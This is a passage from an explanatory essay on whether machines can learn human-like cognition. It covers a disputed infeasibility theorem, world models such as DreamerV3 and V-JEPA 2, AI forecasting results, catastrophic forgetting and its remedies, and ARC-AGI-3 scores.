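Human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and the scenes that people look at contain objects made of parts. The theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and Van Rooij has implied that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that it excludes very little. A program that prints gibberish meets it, and so does one that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be practically impossible to reverse.

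### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems give another reason why the distribution a learner faces matters. Guerzhoy summarises them as implying that no model is necessarily better than another on an arbitrary problem, although a good model exists for any particular computable function.

Suppose that whether a bus is late depends only on whether it is raining and whether it is a weekday. There are then four kinds of morning and 2^4 = 16 possible rules for when the bus is late. A newcomer has seen it arrive on time on a dry weekday and a dry Sunday, and late on a wet weekday. Two of the sixteen rules fit these observations, and they differ only on whether the bus is late on a wet Sunday. Any method of guessing the fourth case from the other three will be right under exactly eight of the sixteen rules, so no method is better than any other on average.

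The newcomer who assumes that only rain matters will guess "late". This assumption is an inductive bias. It helps in a city where rain delays buses every day, but would lead to wrong guesses in a city where the opposite held on Sundays. Learning works because the world follows some rules much more often than others, and a good learner's biases suit the world it is in.

These theorems hold even for a learner with unlimited time, whereas the obstacle in the Ingenia Theorem is time. If a perfect program exists in Perfect-vs-Chance, an engineer with enough time would find it by trying every program up to size k. Inductive bias matters here because it determines which programs a learner tries first. Convolution provided a useful bias for photographs, and some other bias might work for human behaviour. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody knows which biases would work and that we may never find them,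 but this does not prove that none exist.

Children's development suggests that suitable biases exist. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, so if the theorem really covered human behaviour, it would also cover the method a child's brain uses. Yet children become human-like adults in about twenty years. They are not an exact counterexample, because they do more than observe samples of other people's behaviour, and they start with biases produced by evolution. But the proof would have to rule out biases of that kind.

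### Could someone repair the proof?

One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, including encryption, with pencil and paper. If someone encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers used only once, no machine could learn to predict the resulting text without the pad. Guerzhoy grants this but thinks the example proves nothing interesting, because the pad has been kept out of the data. If the data included the intermediate steps of a calculation, or a program for carrying it out, the learning problem might become easy.

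In practice such steps are often missing. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (2025) notes that textbooks and websites usually preserve a clean solution and almost never the false starts and backtracking behind it. That makes reasoning harder to learn from what people have written, but it does not prove that learning it is infeasible, because engineers can collect or generate better records.

Finding some hard parts would also not be enough, because Dr. Ingenia's program is scored on its average over all situations and only has to beat chance slightly. If it behaved like a person in one situation out of ten and guessed in the rest, it would still pass. This low standard made the theorem look strong, but it also means the theorem applies to people only if almost all of their behaviour is unpredictable. Existing language models already choose words that a person might write far more often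 than random guessing would. This doesn't strictly refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so it also doesn't establish whether the situations people actually face are large enough to make learning infeasible.

In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) models machine learning as producing probability distributions that a computer can calculate efficiently. He argues that probabilities let such models handle processes too complex to predict outright. For example, a model that gives each bit of an encrypted message a 50 per cent chance of being 1 would fail Dr. Ingenia's test on those bits, even though no person without the key could do better.

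Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to Guerzhoy or a repaired proof. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy also questioned the assumption that P ≠ NP. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable when P ≠ NP, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument is weaker than his original objection. As he acknowledges, an observation selection effect could explain why we see such an unlikely event. Evolution also did not learn from recorded human behaviour, so its success is weak evidence of what a machine could learn from such records.

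### What a valid proof would need

Nobody has proved whether learning human cognition from data is feasible. Guerzhoy claims only that the attempted proof of infeasibility fails.

To prove infeasibility, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, or at least identify a property of it that makes it hard to learn. They would also have to define "human-like". *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on that definition. Researchers can compare a model with people by asking it questions, measuring the probabilities it gives to words, or examining its internal representations, and a model that closely matches people on one measure may not on another. The required accuracy matters too. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues that general intelligence needs exact learning, and cites networks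 that learned to add but never added perfectly when the numbers were longer than those they had trained on. Exact learning is a far higher standard than beating chance, and people without pencil and paper would also fail to meet it.

The proof would then have to cover every learning method and bias that engineers might use, and every kind of data they might collect. It would probably need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Hirahara and Nanashima's *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* considers a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard even in typical cases, but there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It shows that strong learning algorithms would exist in that world, so learning need not be hard even if NP problems typically are.

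A proof of feasibility would need the same definitions of human behaviour and of success. It would also have to name a learning method and show that the method succeeds with a practical amount of data and computation. Guerzhoy thinks that if a system with human-level language ever appears, someone will demonstrate it before anyone proves that one is possible.

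## Do artificial systems model and predict the world?

There is no proof either way, so the evidence has to come from existing systems. Prediction is the natural first capacity to examine, because developers train most current AI systems by making them predict something.

A predictive model gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the system's past observations and current action, or P(next observation | past observations, action). For a commuter at a bus stop, such a model gives one probability of seeing a bus in the next minute if they stay put and another if they walk round the corner. A world model is an internal model of this kind. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) warns that researchers use the term inconsistently. Some reserve it for an explicit simulator that a program can run forward, while others include any predictive structure inside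 a network such as a language model.

### Seeing and doing

A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm. Suppose storms come on 20 days out of 100, and the needle falls before 18 of them and on 8 of the other days. Someone who sees the needle fall should put the chance of a storm at 18 in 26, or 69 per cent. But if they push the needle down themselves, they should keep their estimate at 20 per cent, because low air pressure causes both the storm and the fall of the needle, and pushing the needle does not change the air pressure.

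Oh presents this distinction as part of a hierarchy proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is association, or what one should expect after seeing something. The next is intervention, or what would happen if one did something. The highest level is counterfactuals, such as whether the storm would still have come if somebody had held the needle up.

Records of barometer readings and storms cannot by themselves show which causes which, however many there are, but pushing the barometer's needle once and watching the weather can. A system that acts can run this test itself, while a system that learns from text depends on people having run it and written down the result. They often have, so a language model can learn from a physics book that pushing the needle does not bring rain.

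### Predicting the next word

A language model turns the text so far into tokens, passes them through its network and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, the next token is already known, and the loss is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If "late" comes next and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 2 bits. With a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 1 bit, and with 1/1024 it would be 10 bits. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the loss on similar text.

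This loss is lowest, on average, when a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose the next word after some phrase is "late" three times in four and "early" otherwise. A model that gives them probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent has an average loss of 0.81 bits. One that gives 50 per cent to each averages 1 bit, and one that gives 99 per cent to "late" averages 1.67, because its loss is large whenever the word is "early".

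Knowledge also improves next-word prediction. After "The capital of France is", a model that has learned only English grammar must spread its probability over thousands of names, so its loss on "Paris" may be 10 bits or more, while a model that has learned the answer has almost no loss. Learning about grammar, geography, arithmetic and people's habits reduces the loss on different parts of the text, which is why such a simple training task can produce such varied abilities.

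But the loss measures how well the model predicts text, so learning a common mistake lowers it too. The loss also weights knowledge by how often it comes up, so a fact that changes one word in a million barely affects the average. In this first stage of training, the model learns what usually follows what in text written by others. It learns from the consequences of its own actions only if developers later train it as an agent.

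### Rehearsing in a learned simulator

DreamerV3, a program that Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns from its own actions from the start. It works in a cycle:

1. Encode. A network compresses each picture from a game into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state.
2. Predict. Another network takes the latent state, a running memory of what came before and the chosen action, and predicts the next latent state. It also predicts the reward, the number of points the action earns. Training brings the prediction closer to what the encoder produces from the actual next picture.
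3. Rehearse. Starting from a remembered moment, the program runs its predictions forward for about 15 steps without touching the game. Two more networks, which choose actions and estimate the reward still to come, learn from these imagined sequences.
4. Act. The program plays the real game with its improved choices, records what happens and returns to the first step.

Oh describes a general scheme that many world models follow and explains two of its features. A running memory keeps track of things out of view. The program also draws each predicted state at random from a range of possibilities, so one starting point leads to many different rehearsals. Because the simulator is separate from the goal, a program can in principle reuse it for a new task without relearning how the world works.

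Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on Minecraft, a video game that generates a new landscape for each session. To get a diamond, a player has to complete a series of steps that include collecting wood, making a table and a wooden pickaxe, mining stone and smelting iron. The program earned a point for each of twelve such milestones. It was the first program to get diamonds without learning from human play. Every copy they trained found at least one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Practised players need less than an hour. The researchers made blocks break faster than normal because a program that tries actions at random rarely hits the same block long enough to break it.

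A successor, Dreamer 4, learned its simulator from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised only inside that simulator. When its developers tested it in the real game, it obtained a diamond in less than 1% of attempts. That rate is low, but obtaining a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the program had never acted in the real game before the test.

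### Predicting what matters in a video

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts an abstract description of a video rather than its pixels, because predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict or would care about, such as how each leaf on a tree will flutter. During training, an encoder turns a video with parts blanked out into lists of numbers, and a predictor uses them to predict the lists for the missing parts. A second encoder, which processes the whole video, provides the correct lists.

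With this method, the network could make perfect predictions without learning anything if both encoders gave the same numbers for every video. To discourage this, instead of training the second encoder directly, the developers set its weights to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights.

After V-JEPA 2 had learned from watching alone, its developers trained it to predict the effects of actions. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. They then tested it in a laboratory that was not in the training data, giving it a picture of the desired result. The program predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, carried out the beginning of the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the picture, and repeated the process with a new camera image. It picked up and placed a cup in 80 per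 cent of attempts and a box in 65 per cent. Each action took about 16 seconds of computation, and for these longer tasks people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the final one.

### Worlds that people can walk through

Interactive video models go back to predicting pictures but let the viewer act. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, starts from a written description and generates 24 pictures a second, each depending on the earlier ones and on which way the user moves. If the user paints a wall, walks away and returns, the paint is usually still there, although nobody programmed this behavior and the model stores no map of the place. Google DeepMind said the model's visual memory lasts about a minute and a world stays consistent for a few minutes.

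In January 2026 Google opened Project Genie, a version of Genie 3, to some subscribers, who could generate worlds lasting up to 60 seconds. Google's sister company Waymo adapted Genie 3 to simulate rare dangers for self-driving cars, including tornadoes. Such a simulator is useful for training only if the simulated road behaves like a real one, and looking realistic is weak evidence that it does.

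In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simple simulated scenes whose physics they knew exactly. The generators made accurate videos of motions similar to those in training but failed at speeds outside the training range. In one experiment, the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares. When a new video began with a blue ball, the generators often turned it into a blue square as it moved. They had apparently matched the new scene to the most similar training example, giving colour more weight than shape, and had not learned that objects keep their shape.

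### Does accurate prediction bring an accurate model?

The best evidence that an artificial system can model the world comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million computer-generated games, each written as a list of the squares where players placed their discs. They gave the network no picture of the board and no rules. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal about once in 10,000 times.

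Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the main network's internal activity as input and classifies each square as empty, black or white. The probe misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26 per cent when it was trained on a network with random weights. They also changed the main network's activity so that the probe's output showed one disc flipped. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. So the network represented the board and used that representation to choose moves.

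Keyon Vafa and colleagues got less encouraging results in 2024, when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the networks produced was legal. Yet when the researchers reconstructed the map that the directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them crossing over others at impossible angles. Nearly 100 per cent of the networks' routes were valid on ordinary journeys, but that share fell to about 67 per cent with unexpected detours at 1 per cent of turns. A network trained on random routes performed much better with detours than one trained on efficient routes, probably because its training data included what happens after bad turns as well as good ones.

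Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, study what a network learns from one task that it can use in another. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits accurately, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained them and could be applied to new problems. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. Its error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

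They then trained the same network further on examples of the force between sun and planet in 9,000 systems, and searched for the formula that best described its answers for other systems. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network's answers on five different samples fitted five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on only one mass and not on distance. A very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

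A light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, so the path alone is not enough to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to account for. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was wrong too. Accurate prediction was not enough to give this network a bias towards the law, but neural networks can find it. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier one that did so after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

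In the same study, the researchers returned to Othello and gave trained networks a hundred small tasks, each with a 0 or 1 randomly assigned to every board. A network that represents the board should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure and 0.62 on telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the researchers had networks reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong in ways that left the list of legal moves unchanged.

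This need not contradict Li and colleagues. A transformer can look back over the whole game before each move, so it needs to work out only the parts of the board that determine which moves are currently legal. The network may represent most squares well but, when learning something new, give little weight to whether two games have reached the same board. Training on Othello games still helped. Given plenty of examples, the transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs on the board with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent without that training.

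All these networks were small and trained on only one subject. Vafa and colleagues also gave three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the path of a planet and ten values of the force, and asked for the remaining 440. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models could certainly have stated Newton's law. This result is weak evidence about language models in 2026, because the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have appeared since.

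### Forecasting real events

Questions about the future test general models on the actual world, and the answers cannot be in the training data. An AI forecaster is usually a language model in a harness that searches the news, gathers figures and combines several estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, built by FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had read 16 websites and started three subordinate agents. After five minutes it estimated a 7 per cent chance, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and fifty years of vaccine research had failed.

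According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a website where people compete at forecasting, and the Cup's questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning AI. It beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

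Metaculus calls the Cup its most popular human tournament and lets bots enter but not win prizes. Anyone can enter, so the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Entrants also score higher the longer their forecasts stay close to the right answer, which favours a program that can update its forecasts constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such successes to exhibition matches; its writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

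Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. The score, like a language model's training loss, uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring tournament, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the summer one.

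| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant. In spring the two teams shared only 99 questions, and the plausible range for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. The professionals were ahead on 64 per cent of those questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. If anything, that date now looks too late.

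The harness accounts for part of this. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give various language models the same standard prompt and a news summary, and none of them reached the top ten in spring. Much of the agents' advantage over people seems to come from how much research they do. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's electoral board, and Telling the Future says such agents do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. They can look up how often similar things have happened before, while people have to rely on judgement.

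That is prediction from association, and it can be excellent without a deep model of causes. Questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?" require more. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think the AIs are still behind the best people. Even a correct answer would not be enough for someone deciding what to do, because the first event may not cause the second. A party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already weakening, so its victory could be a sign of a recession it did not cause, just as the needle is a sign of a storm.

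### Is text the wrong place to start?

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and left in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is how much data children take in through their eyes. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. The total is about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, which LeCun regards as an advantage because a learner can predict only things that follow a pattern.

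He also argues that errors build up when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a 1 per cent chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, a 100-word answer will stay on course 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-word answer almost never will. But the assumption that errors are irretrievable is doubtful, because current models often correct their own mistakes. Errors also build up in any simulator that uses its own predictions as input, including the kind that LeCun favours. DreamerV3 limits this by predicting only about 15 steps ahead.

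He proposes instead that systems learn from video and action, and predict abstract descriptions as V-JEPA 2 does. A 2025 experiment by Quentin Garrido and colleagues supports this. They showed an earlier V-JEPA pairs of videos, one of which showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The network's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on one test, while a network that predicted pixels and a language model that accepts video both scored near chance. But on a harder set of videos, IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 also did little better than chance, while people were nearly always right.

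The opposing case is that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever the text is about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective naming the murderer. The name carries 3 bits of information for a reader who finds eight suspects equally likely, and almost none for a reader who has understood the clues. The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but real training may stop well short of one. Understanding the clues saves only about 3 bits in a hundred thousand words, and a simple rule such as "the least likely suspect did it" would save some of them without any understanding.

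Li and colleagues' Othello network shows that a model of the world can develop from sequences of moves alone. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found similar evidence in a Llama language model trained on ordinary text rather than maps. A simple probe could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities and landmarks from the model's activity. Systems built on language models also now predict elections and oil prices about as well as professionals, which counts against any version of LeCun's view on which text gives only a superficial grasp of events.

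The street-map and orbit studies are evidence against Sutskever's view, because the networks predicted almost perfectly but had poor underlying models of the world. The studies support LeCun less than they might seem to, because the orbit network learned from coordinates rather than words, so its failure concerns learning by prediction in general. Someone would have to run the same kind of test on V-JEPA 2 to find out whether predicting abstract descriptions avoids the problem. LeCun's case is strongest for space and physical objects, where leading models did very badly on Zhang and colleagues' pictures. The choice between the two approaches is also becoming less stark, since developers already train many language models on images and video and then let them act.

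## Can artificial systems adapt and keep what they learn?

Letting a model act is of limited use if it learns nothing from what happens. The commuter who has learned how much to trust the bus still knows it months later. Developers usually finish training a language model before they release it, so its weights stay the same through every conversation, and anything it learns along the way has to be stored outside them.

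### Skill and the learning of skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of AI had been measuring the wrong thing. A system can be very good at a task because its developers gave it unlimited practice or built the answers in, and its score then says little about how it would cope with anything new. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, and treated skill itself as merely the output. Leaving out some weightings, his definition comes to this:

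intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system has before it starts, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what it has already encountered. Suppose two newcomers with similar backgrounds both learn to catch the bus nine mornings out of ten, but one takes five mornings to reach that rate and the other takes fifty. They are equally skilled, but the first used experience ten times as efficiently. Someone who has lived on the route for twenty years may be more skilled than either, but we can't infer from that how fast they learn.

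The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that this efficiency is one sign of it. That weaker claim is enough here, because adaptation is only one of the commuter's five capacities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical worry, that tests based on defining intelligence this way may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

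A language model's initial training would score poorly on Chollet's measure because it takes trillions of words. But a slow process can produce a fast learner, as evolution did, so the finished model needs to be tested separately.

### Four ways to change after training

A finished system can change its behaviour in four ways, which differ mainly in how long the change lasts and what it costs.

| Method | What persists | For how long | Main cost |
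|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the current input | the text and the network's stored activity | until the conversation ends or the input overflows | memory and computation for every token |
| External memory | notes or records outside the network | until someone deletes them | writing, finding and rereading the right ones |
| Brief retraining on the task | a small, temporary change to the weights | usually until the task is done | a short training run for every task |
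| Lasting changes to the weights | the changed network | until the next change | training, fresh testing and the risk of forgetting |

A model can learn from its current input without further training. Suppose the input is a diary about a bus that reads "Monday, rain, late. Tuesday, dry, on time. Wednesday, rain, late. Thursday, rain," and ends there. Attention can link the last "rain" to the earlier ones and pass on what followed them, so the model gives "late" a high probability. The model has learned from three days of entries that the bus is late when it rains, but it will lose this rule once the diary is no longer in its input.

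Processing a long input takes considerable memory because the system stores the keys and values it has calculated for every earlier token, to avoid recomputing them at each step. In the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, they take up about 330 kilobytes per token. If that model could accept a million tokens, they would take up about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the space needed for the model's weights at two bytes each.

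Models are also worse at this than their fluency suggests. CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in February 2026, gives models long documents containing rules or facts that are not in their training data and sets tasks that depend on them. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every item on a checklist, which has about 17 items on average. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is better evidence of the tasks' difficulty than of current systems' failure.

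An external memory outlasts the conversation. The harness saves notes to a file, then later finds the relevant ones and copies them back into the model's input. It often searches by converting each note into a list of numbers and picking the notes whose lists are closest to the one for the present situation. People can read the notes, correct them and give them to a different model. The weak point is writing the notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that kept rewriting its own notes as it worked. At one step the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step it condensed them to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it scored without notes.

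Brief retraining, or test-time training, has helped most with the puzzles in Chollet's earlier test, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and asks for the same transformation of a new grid. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had a program hold back one of the example pairs, use the others as examples to learn from, and create more by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. The program trained on these briefly, answered the puzzle and discarded the changes. To reduce the computation, it left the network's original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an add-on made of two 4,096 by 16 blocks has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. With this method, a model with 8 billion weights solved 53 per cent of the public validation puzzles.

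Researchers still use adaptation at test time, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that year's progress in Chollet's contests partly to it. The winning score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent in a year.

Lasting changes to a system's weights most closely resemble the changes in the commuter's synapses. The system doesn't have to look up or reread what it learned. These changes are also the hardest to make safely, because every task uses the same weights.

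### How new learning erases old

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number, then to add two, and found that it could no longer add one. They called this catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. An example with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

Suppose task A needs w₁ + w₂ = 2, and training has solved it at (1, 1). Task B needs w₁ = 0. The error on B is w₁², which doesn't depend on w₂, so training on B alone moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1). This solves B, but the weights now add up to 1 instead of 2, so they no longer solve A.

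The weights (0, 2) satisfy both A and B. Gradient descent missed them because reducing the error on B doesn't require raising w₂. If the engineer alternates the tasks, training on A from (0, 1) raises both weights equally, to (0.5, 1.5), and training on B then brings them to (0, 1.5). The next two rounds end at (0, 1.75) and (0, 1.875), and the weights approach (0, 2).

In this case, the network forgot because of the order of its training, not because it lacked capacity. A solution existed, but that order kept gradient descent from finding it. A large language model has far more spare capacity than a network with two weights, but its tasks share weights in the same way, and training it on one company's documents can damage its arithmetic without obvious signs.

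### Replay, penalties and fast weights

Engineers can alternate tasks by mixing old examples into the new training data, a method called replay. It works well and does not always require many old examples. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that, when they continued a language model's training on a new collection of English text, replaying about 5 per cent of old data and managing the step size carefully gave results comparable to retraining from scratch on all the data. But replay requires access to the old data. A company that downloads an open model usually has only its weights, and a hospital may not be allowed to keep its patients' records.

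A penalty does without the old data. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, training on task B minimises

error on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value that weight i had after task A, Fᵢ estimates how much A depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect old learning. Weights that are important for A become hard to change, while the rest can change freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that a network could learn several Atari games in turn this way and keep much of its ability at the earlier ones.

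The formula does poorly on the two-weight example. Both weights matter equally to A, so F₁ = F₂. If both are 1 and λ = 2, the expression is smallest at (0.5, 1), which satisfies neither task. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it resists any change to w₁ even though raising w₂ would make up for it. A version that scores pairs of weights together would penalise only changes to their sum, and the expression would then be smallest at (0, 2). But a network with 100 billion weights has about 10^22 pairs, far too many to store, so engineers use rougher versions and accept some loss.

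The remaining remedy is to separate fast weights from slow ones. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued in 1995 that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus recording new experiences quickly and the cortex absorbing them slowly through repeated replay that mixes them with older memories. The temporary add-ons of test-time training are a simple artificial version. In the two-weight network, an engineer could leave the slow weights at (1, 1) and store a fast change of (−1, 0) for use on task B. The network could then do both tasks, provided the system can identify the current one.

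*Titans* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, builds fast weights into the model. As the model reads, a small network inside it takes gradient steps, which are larger when the text is surprising, and the network's older contents gradually fade. *Nested Learning*, which some of the same researchers published later that year, updates different parts of a model at different speeds. Both designs beat ordinary transformers of the same size on language tests. The models had at most 1.3 billion weights, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in a model a hundred times as large.

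Results on more conventional models are easier to interpret. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then measured how much general knowledge it kept. Retraining all the weights in the ordinary way cut its score on a standard set of questions by 89 per cent, and training a small add-on cut it by 71 per cent. When they gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for other text, the score fell by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

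How much a model forgets also depends on what it practises on. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, compared training on other people's answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, apparently because it finds solutions close to the model's existing behaviour. In January 2026 Shenfeld and another group of colleagues used this finding to teach models from demonstrations. One copy of the model is given the demonstration in its input and guides the training of a second copy that is not. This turns what the model learns from its input into a change in the weights. In their tests, a single model acquired several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. That is far fewer skills than a person learns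 over a working life, but forgetting now looks more like an engineering problem than a barrier.

### Games without instructions

The best-known test of adaptation is ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation Chollet co-founded. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stresses that nobody tells the player the rules or the objective. A coloured block might be a door, a key or the player's character, and the player can find out only by trying actions and seeing what changes.

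Each game has several levels. *VISTA* (2026), which describes one system for playing the games, explains that the levels share underlying mechanics but keep adding new objects and constraints, so a player has to carry earlier discoveries forward. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation withholds the rest and uses 55 of them, called "semi-private", for its official tests of models.

The score measures how efficiently a player learns, based on how many actions it takes and not on how long it thinks. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a, the level scores (h/a)², capped at 1.15. *Schema* (2026) gives the full formula, which weights each level by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a game of six levels, the weights add up to 21. A system that completes only the first three levels, in exactly the baseline number of actions, scores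 (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions on those levels, it scores 7 per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Humans are said to score 100 per cent because people have solved every game, but a typical person would score lower, because half of those who finish a level take more actions than the median and others never finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

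At the release, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The foundation's revised figure for the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, is 0.50 per cent. The scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Month of result (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
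| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal's news report on the foundation's annual results, so they are less certain than the others, but they fit the earlier pattern.

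### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same weights and differ because the two harnesses retain different information. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

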